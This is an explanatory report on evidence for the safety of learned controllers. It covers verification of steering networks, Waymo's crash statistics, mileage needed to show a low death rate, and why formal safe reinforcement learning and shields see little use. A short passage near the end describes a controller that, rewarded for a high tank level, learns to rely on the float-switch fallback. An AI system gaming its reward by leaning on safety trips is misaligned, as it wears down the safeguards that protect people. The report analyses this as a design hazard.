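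One network, trained only in clear conditions, drove on a simulated urban road. Its average steering error was 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog but 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at 41% strength. With a low sun, the error was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%. The network would have passed in both conditions if its error had been calculated only at full strength.

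However, it had not passed the driving tests. The car left its lane on every lap with fog or low sun at full strength. Ghalan and colleagues attribute those failures to the worse errors at intermediate strengths, but that explanation is incomplete because the laps were at full strength. The method calculates steering from images captured at fixed points, as in a replayed log. Once a real or simulated car drifts, its camera captures a different view, and the next error may be larger. The 1.85 seconds is meant to allow for this, but the researchers fitted it to laps on another road. The tolerance is therefore too uncertain to judge 1.01 either way, but 1.87 is a clearer warning.

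A second network, trained in all the conditions, stayed in its lane in full fog and at night. Its calculated error stayed within the tolerance at every single strength of fog or darkness, but could reach 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night if the strength changed from one point to the next. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car in intermediate or changing conditions, so whether it would leave its lane in them is still unknown.

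With the same strength along the whole road, ordinary tests at ten strengths would probably have exposed the low-sun problem. Testing is much harder when the strength varies along the road, because ten strengths at each of the 133 test points give 10¹³³ combinations. Bound propagation covered all of them, and every strength in between, in a few minutes. When it shows that the error stays within the tolerance, that result holds for the whole set, which a search that finds no failures can't establish.

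The set is still limited to blends of simulated images, at one speed, for small networks that only steer. The calculation also measures only how far fog or darkness moves the steering from the same network's steering in clear air. In low sun, the second network was verified as within tolerance, yet on its laps it used the entire 67 cm.

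## Can miles driven show that a neural driver is safe?

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have many fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, but not enough to show the same for deaths. Such evidence matters most for end-to-end policies, because engineers have fewer other ways to check them. In an end-to-end policy, one network, or a chain of networks trained as one, turns sensor data directly into a driving path or commands.

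### Why an end-to-end policy depends on statistics

In a modular stack, engineers can write a requirement for each part. For example, they might require the perception module to detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 m, which they can test on labelled images without driving a car. If a car later fails to slow for a pedestrian, they can check each module's output to see whether the car missed her or wrongly predicted that she would wait. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that clear objectives and fairly interpretable failures make modular designs attractive.

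They also explain why many developers are giving up those advantages. A perception module may improve its detection score by finding parked cars that don't affect the drive. A prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner can't use, and each handover between modules can discard information from the sensor data. Training all the modules together to drive well lets each one learn to pass on information the next one can use.

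Early end-to-end systems turned camera images directly into steering commands. Most current ones also produce intermediate outputs, such as a list of objects or a view of the road from above, and some add a safety filter. Engineers can inspect these outputs, but a correct list of objects doesn't guarantee a safe path. Guan and colleagues list run-time safety assurance as one of the field's open problems.

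A safety case for such a network can still have a clear structure. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents one for SimLingo, a network that drives from camera images and written instructions. Much of the argument is divided by driving situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. In each situation the network has to follow safe instructions and refuse dangerous ones, such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian. But the evidence for each part of the argument has to come mainly from how the network behaves, and this case covers only driving in a simulator. On real roads, the most direct evidence of behaviour is the number of crashes and miles driven.

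### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). If the car has driven n miles without a death, we can rule out any rate that would have made this very unlikely. For a confidence level C, that means setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C, which gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

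*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That figure is −ln(0.05), or 3.0, divided by 0.0000000109. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same calculation limits what four uneventful years can show about the column at Yokkaichi.

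A single death raises the number of miles required. The table uses the exact version of the formula to give the distance a fleet must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below 1.09.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A car with a fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87% chance of passing at 578 million miles. But Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car with a death rate only 20% below the human rate would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it is better, and a car 5% below would need 215 billion. Just estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

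Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. For reported injuries, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one. But they concluded that developers couldn't drive enough miles to establish a car's death rate before releasing it. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo has now driven more than 200 times as far, but mostly while carrying the public.

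### Can earlier evidence reduce the mileage?

The 95% in this calculation means that a car as deadly as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. It is not the probability that a car that covers that distance without one is safer than the average human driver.

Bayesian methods do give a probability of that kind, and they can include what engineers learned from simulations and track tests. Suppose the death rate can only be one-tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, and earlier evidence makes engineers 90% sure it is the lower one. After 36 million miles without a death, they can be 95% sure. If they had started at 50%, they would have needed 142 million miles.

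The saving depends on the engineers' initial 90% confidence being justified. If a simulator left out a rare danger that has also not yet come up in road testing, that confidence was too high, and 36 million miles without a death may not correct it. A death at the end of those miles would lower their confidence from 95% to about 49%, because in this example a death is 20 times as likely under the higher rate.

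### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It found significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with suspected serious injuries than for human drivers. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87–99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

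By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo publishes the results on its safety hub, using crash reports it must submit to NHTSA. The counts below are calculated from its published reductions. The ranges are 95% intervals that allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
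|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance probably doesn't explain differences this large. The last row is the least certain, because two more serious crashes would have cut the reduction from 95% to 91%. Some city figures rest on even less data. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. They would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

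Junctions account for nearly half of the overall reduction in injury crashes. Waymo had 15 injury crashes there, against an expected 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 with injuries, against an expected 169, and these make up almost half of all its injury crashes.

### What an outside institute found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a kerb, which a human driver wouldn't report to the police.

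Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and years. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 64 gives a range of roughly 59–75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The journal version, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), adds that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In many of the rear-end crashes in Waymo's record, therefore, another vehicle probably hit Waymo's car.

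In two of the four cities that IIHS covered, its figure is far from Waymo's own:

| City | IIHS, crashes worth reporting to police | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

Austin is easy to explain because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024 and IIHS had a small sample, but San Francisco is harder. The two columns cover different crashes over different periods. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and crash rates tend to be higher in dense districts. Its San Francisco benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that inconsistent police reporting could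 explain the low IIHS figure. Nobody has published a calculation that reconciles the two numbers, so the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is less certain than it appears from either one.

Teoh and colleagues made independent judgements in the IIHS study, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports, although NHTSA can act against a company that reports badly. They also warn that researchers won't be able to keep reading every report by hand as fleets grow.

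### What does the record show about deaths?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant result. It includes fatal crashes in the serious-injury group, so at most three crashes in that group were fatal. The number could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this group until it obtains the police report.

At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, their mileage would still be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If all three serious crashes were fatal, the data would be compatible with a true rate as high as 2.9 per 100 million miles. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, since it covers freeways and every kind of vehicle.

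Deaths are probably less frequent with Waymo's cars than with human drivers, but the evidence is indirect and comes from injuries and simulation. If serious-injury crashes fell by 95% and deaths didn't fall at all, a serious crash would have to be about 20 times as likely to kill someone when a Waymo car was involved. The cars also have no drunk or distracted driver, and Waymo designed them to obey speed limits. In Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

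### Is the human benchmark fair?

The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, 41% of fatal crashes in the United States involve alcohol. If nearly all miles are driven sober, the rate without those crashes is about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and the number of failure-free miles required rises from 275 million to 466 million. Waymo argues that the whole driving population is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on road safety today, and points out that nobody has reliable figures for miles driven by unimpaired people.

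Data do exist for a stricter comparison, with newer cars. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. It found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the difference.

Under-reporting matters more. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. That would still be large, but some of Waymo's claims depend heavily on the correction. For example, Waymo (2026) claims that at least 841 people avoided injury, which matches the difference between the 1,024 expected crashes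 and the 183 observed. Without the correction, the difference would be 513. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons don't use the correction, so they are useful checks.

Easier roads probably explain less of Waymo's lower crash rates than one might expect. Waymo's benchmark covers the same counties and kinds of street, and adjusts for where its cars drive. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night, so a taxi service that drives more at night than ordinary drivers do would look worse than it should. The cars also travel empty some of the time, which could reduce injuries. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

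Other limits are harder to correct. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human drivers' crashes don't list untouched vehicles. If a van swerved around a stopped robotaxi and hit a cyclist, the crash would not count against Waymo. The same exclusion applies to human drivers, but a fleet that stops in odd places may cause more such crashes than they do.

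### New software, old miles

The mileage formula assumes a constant rate, but each software release can change that rate. Waymo combines miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few in each group for a firm result. It defends this as normal practice in road-safety research, where studies of automatic braking often combine data from several manufacturers. Combining miles works for judging a technology's overall effect, which Waymo says is the hub's purpose. Waymo relies on its safety case to decide whether a particular release is ready.

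Suppose a fleet drives 265 million miles without a death, then installs a release that is five times as deadly as a human driver. The fleet has a 58% chance of driving the next 10 million miles without a death, so it could easily reach 275 million death-free miles and pass Kalra and Paddock's test with software that should not be on the road. A test of the new release alone would have to count miles from zero.

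Waymo added 214.6 million miles in the 17 months after its peer-reviewed study, or about 12.6 million a month. At that pace, a single software release would have to run in every car for almost 22 months to cover the 275 million miles needed even if nobody died. Engineers would have to leave known faults unfixed during that time to collect the evidence.

Common outcomes can reveal a problem much sooner. In 3 million miles, about a week of driving for the fleet, human drivers would have 11 injury crashes and Waymo's cars would normally have two. If a release made the cars as dangerous as the average human driver, the rise in injury crashes would probably be visible within a week or two. A fault that rarely injures anyone could go undetected much longer.

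The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, which Kalra and Paddock attribute largely to better vehicle design.

### How a good average hides a fault

An avoidable fault could injure people repeatedly while barely changing the overall crash statistic. Suppose one fault makes a car hit a pedestrian once in every 20 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, it would cause about 14 more injury crashes. Waymo's total would rise from 183 to 197, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

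Injury-crash rates don't include faults that haven't yet injured anyone. In Austin, where the school district counted 20 illegal passes of school buses, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and no serious ones. Both figures can be correct. Streetsblog criticises the IIHS study for counting collisions but not passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo's comparison also leaves out the incidents in closed freeway lanes that led to California's ban, both because they caused no crashes and because the comparison covers only surface streets.

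Engineers looking for a fault of this kind need to measure violations per thousand stopped school buses that the cars encounter. They could then use that rate to check whether a repair had worked. Violations per million miles are less useful for this because they depend mostly on how often the cars meet a stopped school bus.

### Can Tesla or Wayve rely on Waymo's figures?

Waymo's record reflects everything that was operating during those miles, including the learned driver, the validation layer, the operating limits, detailed maps, three kinds of sensor and remote staff. Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it to expand safely. The crash statistics can't show how many crashes there would have been if any one of these had been missing, so they are weak evidence that a network driving alone would be safe.

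Tesla and Wayve, which are developing end-to-end systems, need records of their own. The IIHS study gives no crash rate for either. Companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but not the miles they drive or whether a person was at the wheel. Of the companies whose crashes IIHS studied, only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Without mileage, nobody can tell from a crash count whether a fleet is safe, because a large, safe fleet can have as many crashes as a small, dangerous one. The study also ends in 2024, before Tesla opened its robotaxi service.

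Tesla also sells a supervised system, in which the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Its crash rate measures the person and the software together. Suppose supervised cars crash once in 5 million miles, and their drivers correct 99 out of every 100 dangerous errors. The software then makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles, and removing the driver could make crashes 100 times as frequent. Owners can also choose where to use the system, and if they use it mainly on quiet roads, its crash rate will look low compared with that of all driving.

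Supervision can also create problems. IIHS warns that monitoring a partly automated car is monotonous and that many drivers trust such systems too much. A supervised crash rate could therefore overstate or understate the risk of the same software operating without a driver. This also applies to any miles Wayve drives with a person at the wheel.

### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026, Waymo published ten lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, explained them in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He argued that even the best AI models still make things up, and that a car on the road can't try again after a mistake.

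Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that he is wrong. According to Axios, they say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. The technical case for their approach, as Guan and colleagues set it out, is that hand-designed interfaces lose information that a driver trained as a whole can learn to use. If using that information improves judgement in situations nobody wrote a rule for, a modular driver could be easier to inspect and still crash more often. Axios acknowledges that rapid progress in AI could strengthen this case.

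Waymo knows more than anyone about running driverless cars at this scale, which gives its claim some weight. But it also has a commercial interest in safety standards that favour long testing and large amounts of driving data. Axios reports no crash rate or test score for the end-to-end systems that Waymo tried. Even if they failed, that would not necessarily be evidence about Wayve's systems.

The two sides may disagree less about architecture than they appear to. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if its developers train its parts together for the final driving task, even if it keeps lists of objects and a safety filter. Waymo's jointly trained networks might qualify under that definition. Waymo objects to a network with too few safeguards to catch its mistakes, and a rival could answer that objection by adding an independent check without giving up end-to-end training.

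Thirumalai also defended the use of lidar, radar and detailed maps, which is a separate issue from end-to-end training. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so if its cars crashed more often than Waymo's, the cause could be the sensors, the network or the lack of detailed maps. A fair test of end-to-end training would compare two drivers with the same sensors and operating limits.

A rival could match part of Waymo's safety claim without driving hundreds of millions of miles. If human drivers on the rival's streets average 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, as in Waymo's benchmark, about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that the rival's cars have a lower injury crash rate. Showing a rate below Waymo's own 0.67 would take about 4.5 million such miles. The rival would have to publish its driverless mileage along with its crashes, and keep the software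 the same while the miles accumulated.

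## How much did formal safe reinforcement learning contribute, and why not more?

Formal safe reinforcement learning (RL) has contributed very little to the published safety arguments for learned controllers in routine service. No developer of the cooling systems, chemical plants, legged robots or robotaxis described so far bases its published safety argument on a safe RL guarantee, a proved barrier function or a verified shield (a monitor that blocks any action that would break a formally stated rule). The best examples of these methods come from field trials, a laboratory and a design that has not flown.

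Companies publish little, so the absence of a published proof doesn't show that none exists. Guan and colleagues left proprietary driving systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them, and they warn that the public literature may underrepresent the industry's safety validation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) grades robots trained by RL from level 0 (simulation only) to level 5 (commercial products), using only the developers' own reports. The grade depends on where a system has run, so a robot can reach level 5 without any safety proof.

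### The nearest candidates

The closest industrial case is DeepThermal, a system that optimises combustion in coal-fired power stations. Zhan, Xu and colleagues report in *DeepThermal* (2021) that they deployed it at four large plants in China. They trained a neural network on plant records to imitate the boiler, then trained a controller on a mixture of real and simulated data. The controller had to keep an expected total penalty below a set threshold. That total was a weighted sum of penalties for breaking limits on load, pressure and temperature.

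Training enforces the budget by putting a price λ on the cost and adjusting it repeatedly:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − l))

Here C is the estimated average cost and η is a step size. With l = 2 and η = 0.1, an estimated cost of 3 raises the penalty weight by 0.1, and training becomes more cautious. An estimated cost of 1.5 lowers the weight by 0.05, and training can favour burning coal more efficiently. The method therefore aims only to keep the average cost within the limit, which can still allow some violations. Because the costs are added together, fewer pressure violations can also offset more temperature violations. The estimates rely partly on a simulator that Zhan and colleagues call imperfect, so meeting the limit in training does not guarantee that the real boiler will meet it.

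A laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology came closer to a real guarantee. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, describe an arena in which outside researchers can run their own code on up to 20 small wheeled robots. A barrier function h stops the robots from colliding. It is positive while the system is safe, and every command has to satisfy

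dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that rises from zero as h does. On the water tank, h could be the distance from the water to the rim. If α(h) is 0.1h and the pump can change speed instantly, the water may rise at 1 cm/s when it is 10 cm below the rim but only at 0.1 cm/s when it is 1 cm below. It can get closer and closer to the rim but never reaches it. The Robotarium applies the safe command closest to the one the user's code gave.

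This would work for a learned controller as well as for any other code. But the arena is close to ideal for a proof, because an overhead camera tracks every robot and the laboratory built the robots itself. A collision would damage only cheap hardware. The designers also run each program in simulation before letting it move the robots.

| Candidate | What the mathematics covers | How far it got | What is missing |
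|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThermal | Average cost of broken limits, estimated in training | Four power stations | A guarantee for the real boiler |
| Robotarium | Collisions between robots, whatever code they run | Laboratory prototype | A learned controller in a job where failure matters |
| Override on the X-62A | Limits on g-force, altitude and position | Five flights | A learned controller, since a human was flying |
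| Neural ACAS Xu with a table as safety net | Agreement with the standard's tables | Design checked at one pair of speeds | Other speeds, and a flight |

### Is an average the right thing to bound?

Suppose a safe RL method guarantees an average of no more than one violation per 10,000 hours. A fleet of 500 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year runs for a million hours, so it could have 100 violations a year and still meet the guarantee. That may be acceptable if a violation means a server hall gets one degree too warm, but not if it means a robot falls on someone. Because the guarantee limits only the average, all 100 could also happen at one site or in one icy week.

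Pickem and colleagues wanted provable collision avoidance because they designed the Robotarium to run around the clock. They point out that even a small probability of collision becomes a near-certainty over time. At one collision per 10,000 hours, a single robot running continuously would have a 58% chance of at least one collision in a year. Twenty robots would have an average of about 17.5 collisions a year in total.

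*RECREG* (2026) and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) both criticize expected-cost methods as often inappropriate where safety is critical. Both papers propose shields instead, so the criticism favors their own methods, but the arithmetic supports it. The second paper proves a lower bound on the probability that the system meets its constraints at all times. Even that bound has to be very high for a large fleet, because 99.9% per run would allow 1,000 runs in a million to violate the constraints.

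A designer could set a much smaller budget, such as one violation per billion hours. But the algorithm estimates the average from samples, and confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a violation. Only a simulator could supply that many hours, and the result would apply just to the simulator. Operating records don't help much either. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, expect safety violations to be very rare in them, which leaves a learning algorithm with few examples of what to avoid.

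Many safe RL methods also try to prevent accidents during training, but most developers of deployed robots don't need that help. Tang and colleagues found that the more mature systems usually learned in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and then moved to the real robot without further training. They also report that most areas still lack mechanisms for safe exploration when training on real robots, so people have to supervise instead. Google and Trane let controllers experiment on working cooling equipment, but kept the experiments safe by restricting the commands the controllers could send.

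### Where would the model come from?

A guarantee that covers every moment avoids the problem with averages, but it needs a model of the plant and limits on disturbances. According to *RECREG*, engineers build a classical shield from a "safety abstraction", a formal model with only as much detail as the guarantee requires. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the need for such a model and a shortage of tools among the main barriers to using shields. To its authors' knowledge, TEMPEST is the only tool that builds shields for systems with random behaviour.

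The models can become enormous. The tank has only two variables, so dividing each into ten steps gives 100 states. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), a follow-up to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' paper, includes a simulated four-legged robot with 78 observed variables. Dividing these the same way would give 10⁷⁸ states. A good abstraction leaves out most of the variables, but someone then has to show that the omitted ones don't matter for safety.

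For many plants, even a good simulator is hard to build. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues name data-centre cooling as too complex to model properly. DeepThermal's boilers have 70 to 100 main control variables, and some parts are too hot and highly pressurised for sensors to fully measure what happens there.

Plants also change as pumps wear and pipes clog. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* tested how such changes affect trained controllers by altering the simulated machines, for example by changing the length of a pole that a controller had learned to balance. Many of the controllers failed completely. They had no formal guarantees, but a proof based on the original pole would not have covered the new one either.

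Some researchers try to adapt the guarantee to a changing plant. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) replaces a hand-built barrier function with a limit on how quickly the safety cost can change between similar states, combined with conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set a margin for future ones. This approach needs less knowledge of the physics, but the margin can be too small if a new fault produces errors unlike the earlier ones.

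A self-driving car must also perceive its surroundings and respond to other road users. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a car that may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or miss it. The car can crash even after detecting a hazard in time, for example when another car cuts in too closely. They state that no safety concept for perception or driving policy can guarantee that no accidents will happen.

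Popov and colleagues estimate that matching an average German driver requires fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. Suppose that a car has to brake for a hazard 100 times an hour and that one overlooked hazard in ten causes a crash. Even if everything else works perfectly, the car may overlook no more than one hazard in a million. A proof about the planner can't show that the car meets this limit, so engineers have to measure how often the perception system misses hazards.

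The lack of a good model is much of the reason formal safe reinforcement learning did not contribute more on roads and in large plants, but it does not explain every case. InnoCube's engineers relied on a few simple rules even though the equations for a small satellite turning in space are in textbooks and have few variables.

### Safeguards that were already there

An engineer can test the tank's float switch by raising the water, and the result still holds after someone retrains the network, whereas a proof about the network would have to be redone. The X-62A's safety trips had the same advantage.

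Most developers also had such a safeguard before they had a learned controller. Google had its rule-based cooling control, the plant at Yokkaichi had its interlocks, and the cars on Interstate 24 had their factory cruise control. In those cases, a proof about the learned controller would have taken a lot of work and added little to the safety claim.

For legged robots, the difficulty of modelling walking explains the lack of proofs better than the availability of simple fallback controllers does. Legged robots have no older controller that can stop them safely in every posture. If fallbacks were the only reason proofs are lacking, makers of humanoids would be among the most likely to publish them, but they put barriers around the robots instead.

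Standards strengthen the case for safeguards separate from the learned controller. IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction factor for an ordinary control system to less than 10, so a theorem about a learned controller inside one would earn little extra credit unless the controller also met the requirements for safety equipment. The aviation standard F3269 likewise applies its requirements to the monitor and fallback, not to the complex function they supervise. These rules give developers little reason to prove anything about the learned controller, but they don't discourage proofs about the monitor. No company discussed here says that a standard led it to skip a proof, so the influence of standards is inferred. The inference is weaker for cars, because Popov and colleagues describe the established methods of vehicle safety assessment as problematic for functions based on machine learning.

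Dulac-Arnold and colleagues think developers should not rely explicitly on a fallback that takes over when the learned controller breaks a constraint. They warn in a follow-up paper that a controller with no information about its constraints may learn to depend on that fallback. A network controlling the tank, if rewarded for a high water level and not penalized for a trip, could keep filling it until the float switch cut the power. The switch would then operate several times a day, and it could fail each time.

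Expected-cost training would help here. If the cost counts the upsets that the interlock has to stop, the budget limits their average number per year. A layers-of-protection calculation starts with that number, so fewer upsets mean fewer accidents. The controller still has to stay within the budget on the real plant, but engineers can check a rate of one upset a year much more easily than one accident in 100,000 years.

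### What do constraints cost?

Constraints can make a controller slower or less efficient. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues measured this effect for their rule-based guard in simulated driving, using a main score that combines progress along the route with the share of routes completed cleanly. The guard lowered the score from 91.7 to 89.4 on familiar scenes but raised it from 74.8 to 80.6 on unfamiliar ones, because the network made more mistakes there for the guard to correct.

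The guard cut pedestrian collisions from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, but infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the scores without the guard come from a public leaderboard and those with it from the researchers' own runs.

This loss of performance doesn't explain why developers chose overrides instead of proofs, because the guard is itself an override. An interlock or a speed limit reduces performance whether or not anyone has proved that it works. Developers have also willingly accepted such losses, as Google did with its cooling controller.

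A proof could cause a further loss if it covers only a small part of the safe states. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* notes a similar problem: controllers trained for the worst case among many possible plants tend to be overly conservative. Nobody in the cases discussed here compared a proved override with an unproved one on the same machine, so the size of this further loss is unknown.

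### The case for proving the monitor

Researchers in formal methods can reply that an override also needs a proof. A simple rule is easy to inspect, but it can still act too late, as the battery rule did in the balloon simulator, or interfere with control, as the minimum beam power did on the DIII-D tokamak.

A cautious fallback can also be dangerous. In one of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' tests, the network planned a route into the oncoming lane. The guard found no permitted command that would let the car continue, so it stopped the car. The simulator counted this as a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road the car might have stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Engineers trying to prove that stopping is always safe would have had to deal with that case before release. Guan and colleagues add that emergency braking can cause rear-end crashes if it triggers too often. The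 Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

Proving the monitor is easier than proving the network, because the monitor can be much simpler and engineers don't have to analyse what the network has learned. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that filters the commands of any RL algorithm. The shield can start small and grow as data accumulate. On the tank, it would work roughly like this:

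1. Engineers start with a shield that keeps the water below 60 cm.
2. The network learns within that limit, and the data it gathers suggest that 80 cm would also be safe.
3. The system doesn't use the new limit yet. It first collects a separate set of data to test it.
4. If the new limit passes, the shield adopts it. Otherwise the limit stays at 60 cm.

The method applies to a restricted class of models and gives only a probability of staying safe. But it addresses two practical objections to proofs, because engineers don't need a complete model at the start and can retrain the network without replacing the shield.

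This reply is convincing for machines whose state sensors can measure well. It also implies that reinforcement learning deserves little of the credit, since such a shield would protect the tank just as well from a badly written conventional controller.

### What would give proofs a larger role?

Operators would have to write down their safety limits before a proof could cover them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that operators and product managers often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. The building managers in the Trane trials also had trouble specifying theirs.

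Developers could then start by proving narrow claims about well-measured machines, such as that a satellite's wheels can't spin it past a safe rate. These proofs would replace the least certain step in an existing argument without requiring a model of everything the machine might encounter.

On the road, a proof about the planner would have to be combined with measured error rates for perception. Popov and colleagues' model shows one way, by estimating how often hazards arise, how often the car fails to detect them and how often they end in a crash. Standards could supply some of the other assumptions. IEEE 2846, a safety standard for automated vehicles' decisions, already includes a parameter for minimum braking, which Popov and colleagues set to 2 m/s². Regulators would also have to decide how much credit to give a proved monitor whose inputs come from a neural network.

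Outsiders need operating data to judge whether a monitor's assumptions hold in service. Guan and colleagues ask researchers to report what triggers a safety monitor, how often it intervenes and how it affects progress and comfort. The public accounts of the X-62A's safety trips, Loon's safety layer and Waymo's validation layer don't include the number of interventions. Far more interventions than the designers expected would be an early sign that the learned controller or the model was wrong.

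Proofs would matter most if controllers kept learning in service. Tests before release provide little evidence about a network that changes a week later, and a company can't repeat them after every update. A formally verified monitor would still apply, as long as its model of the machine remained correct.
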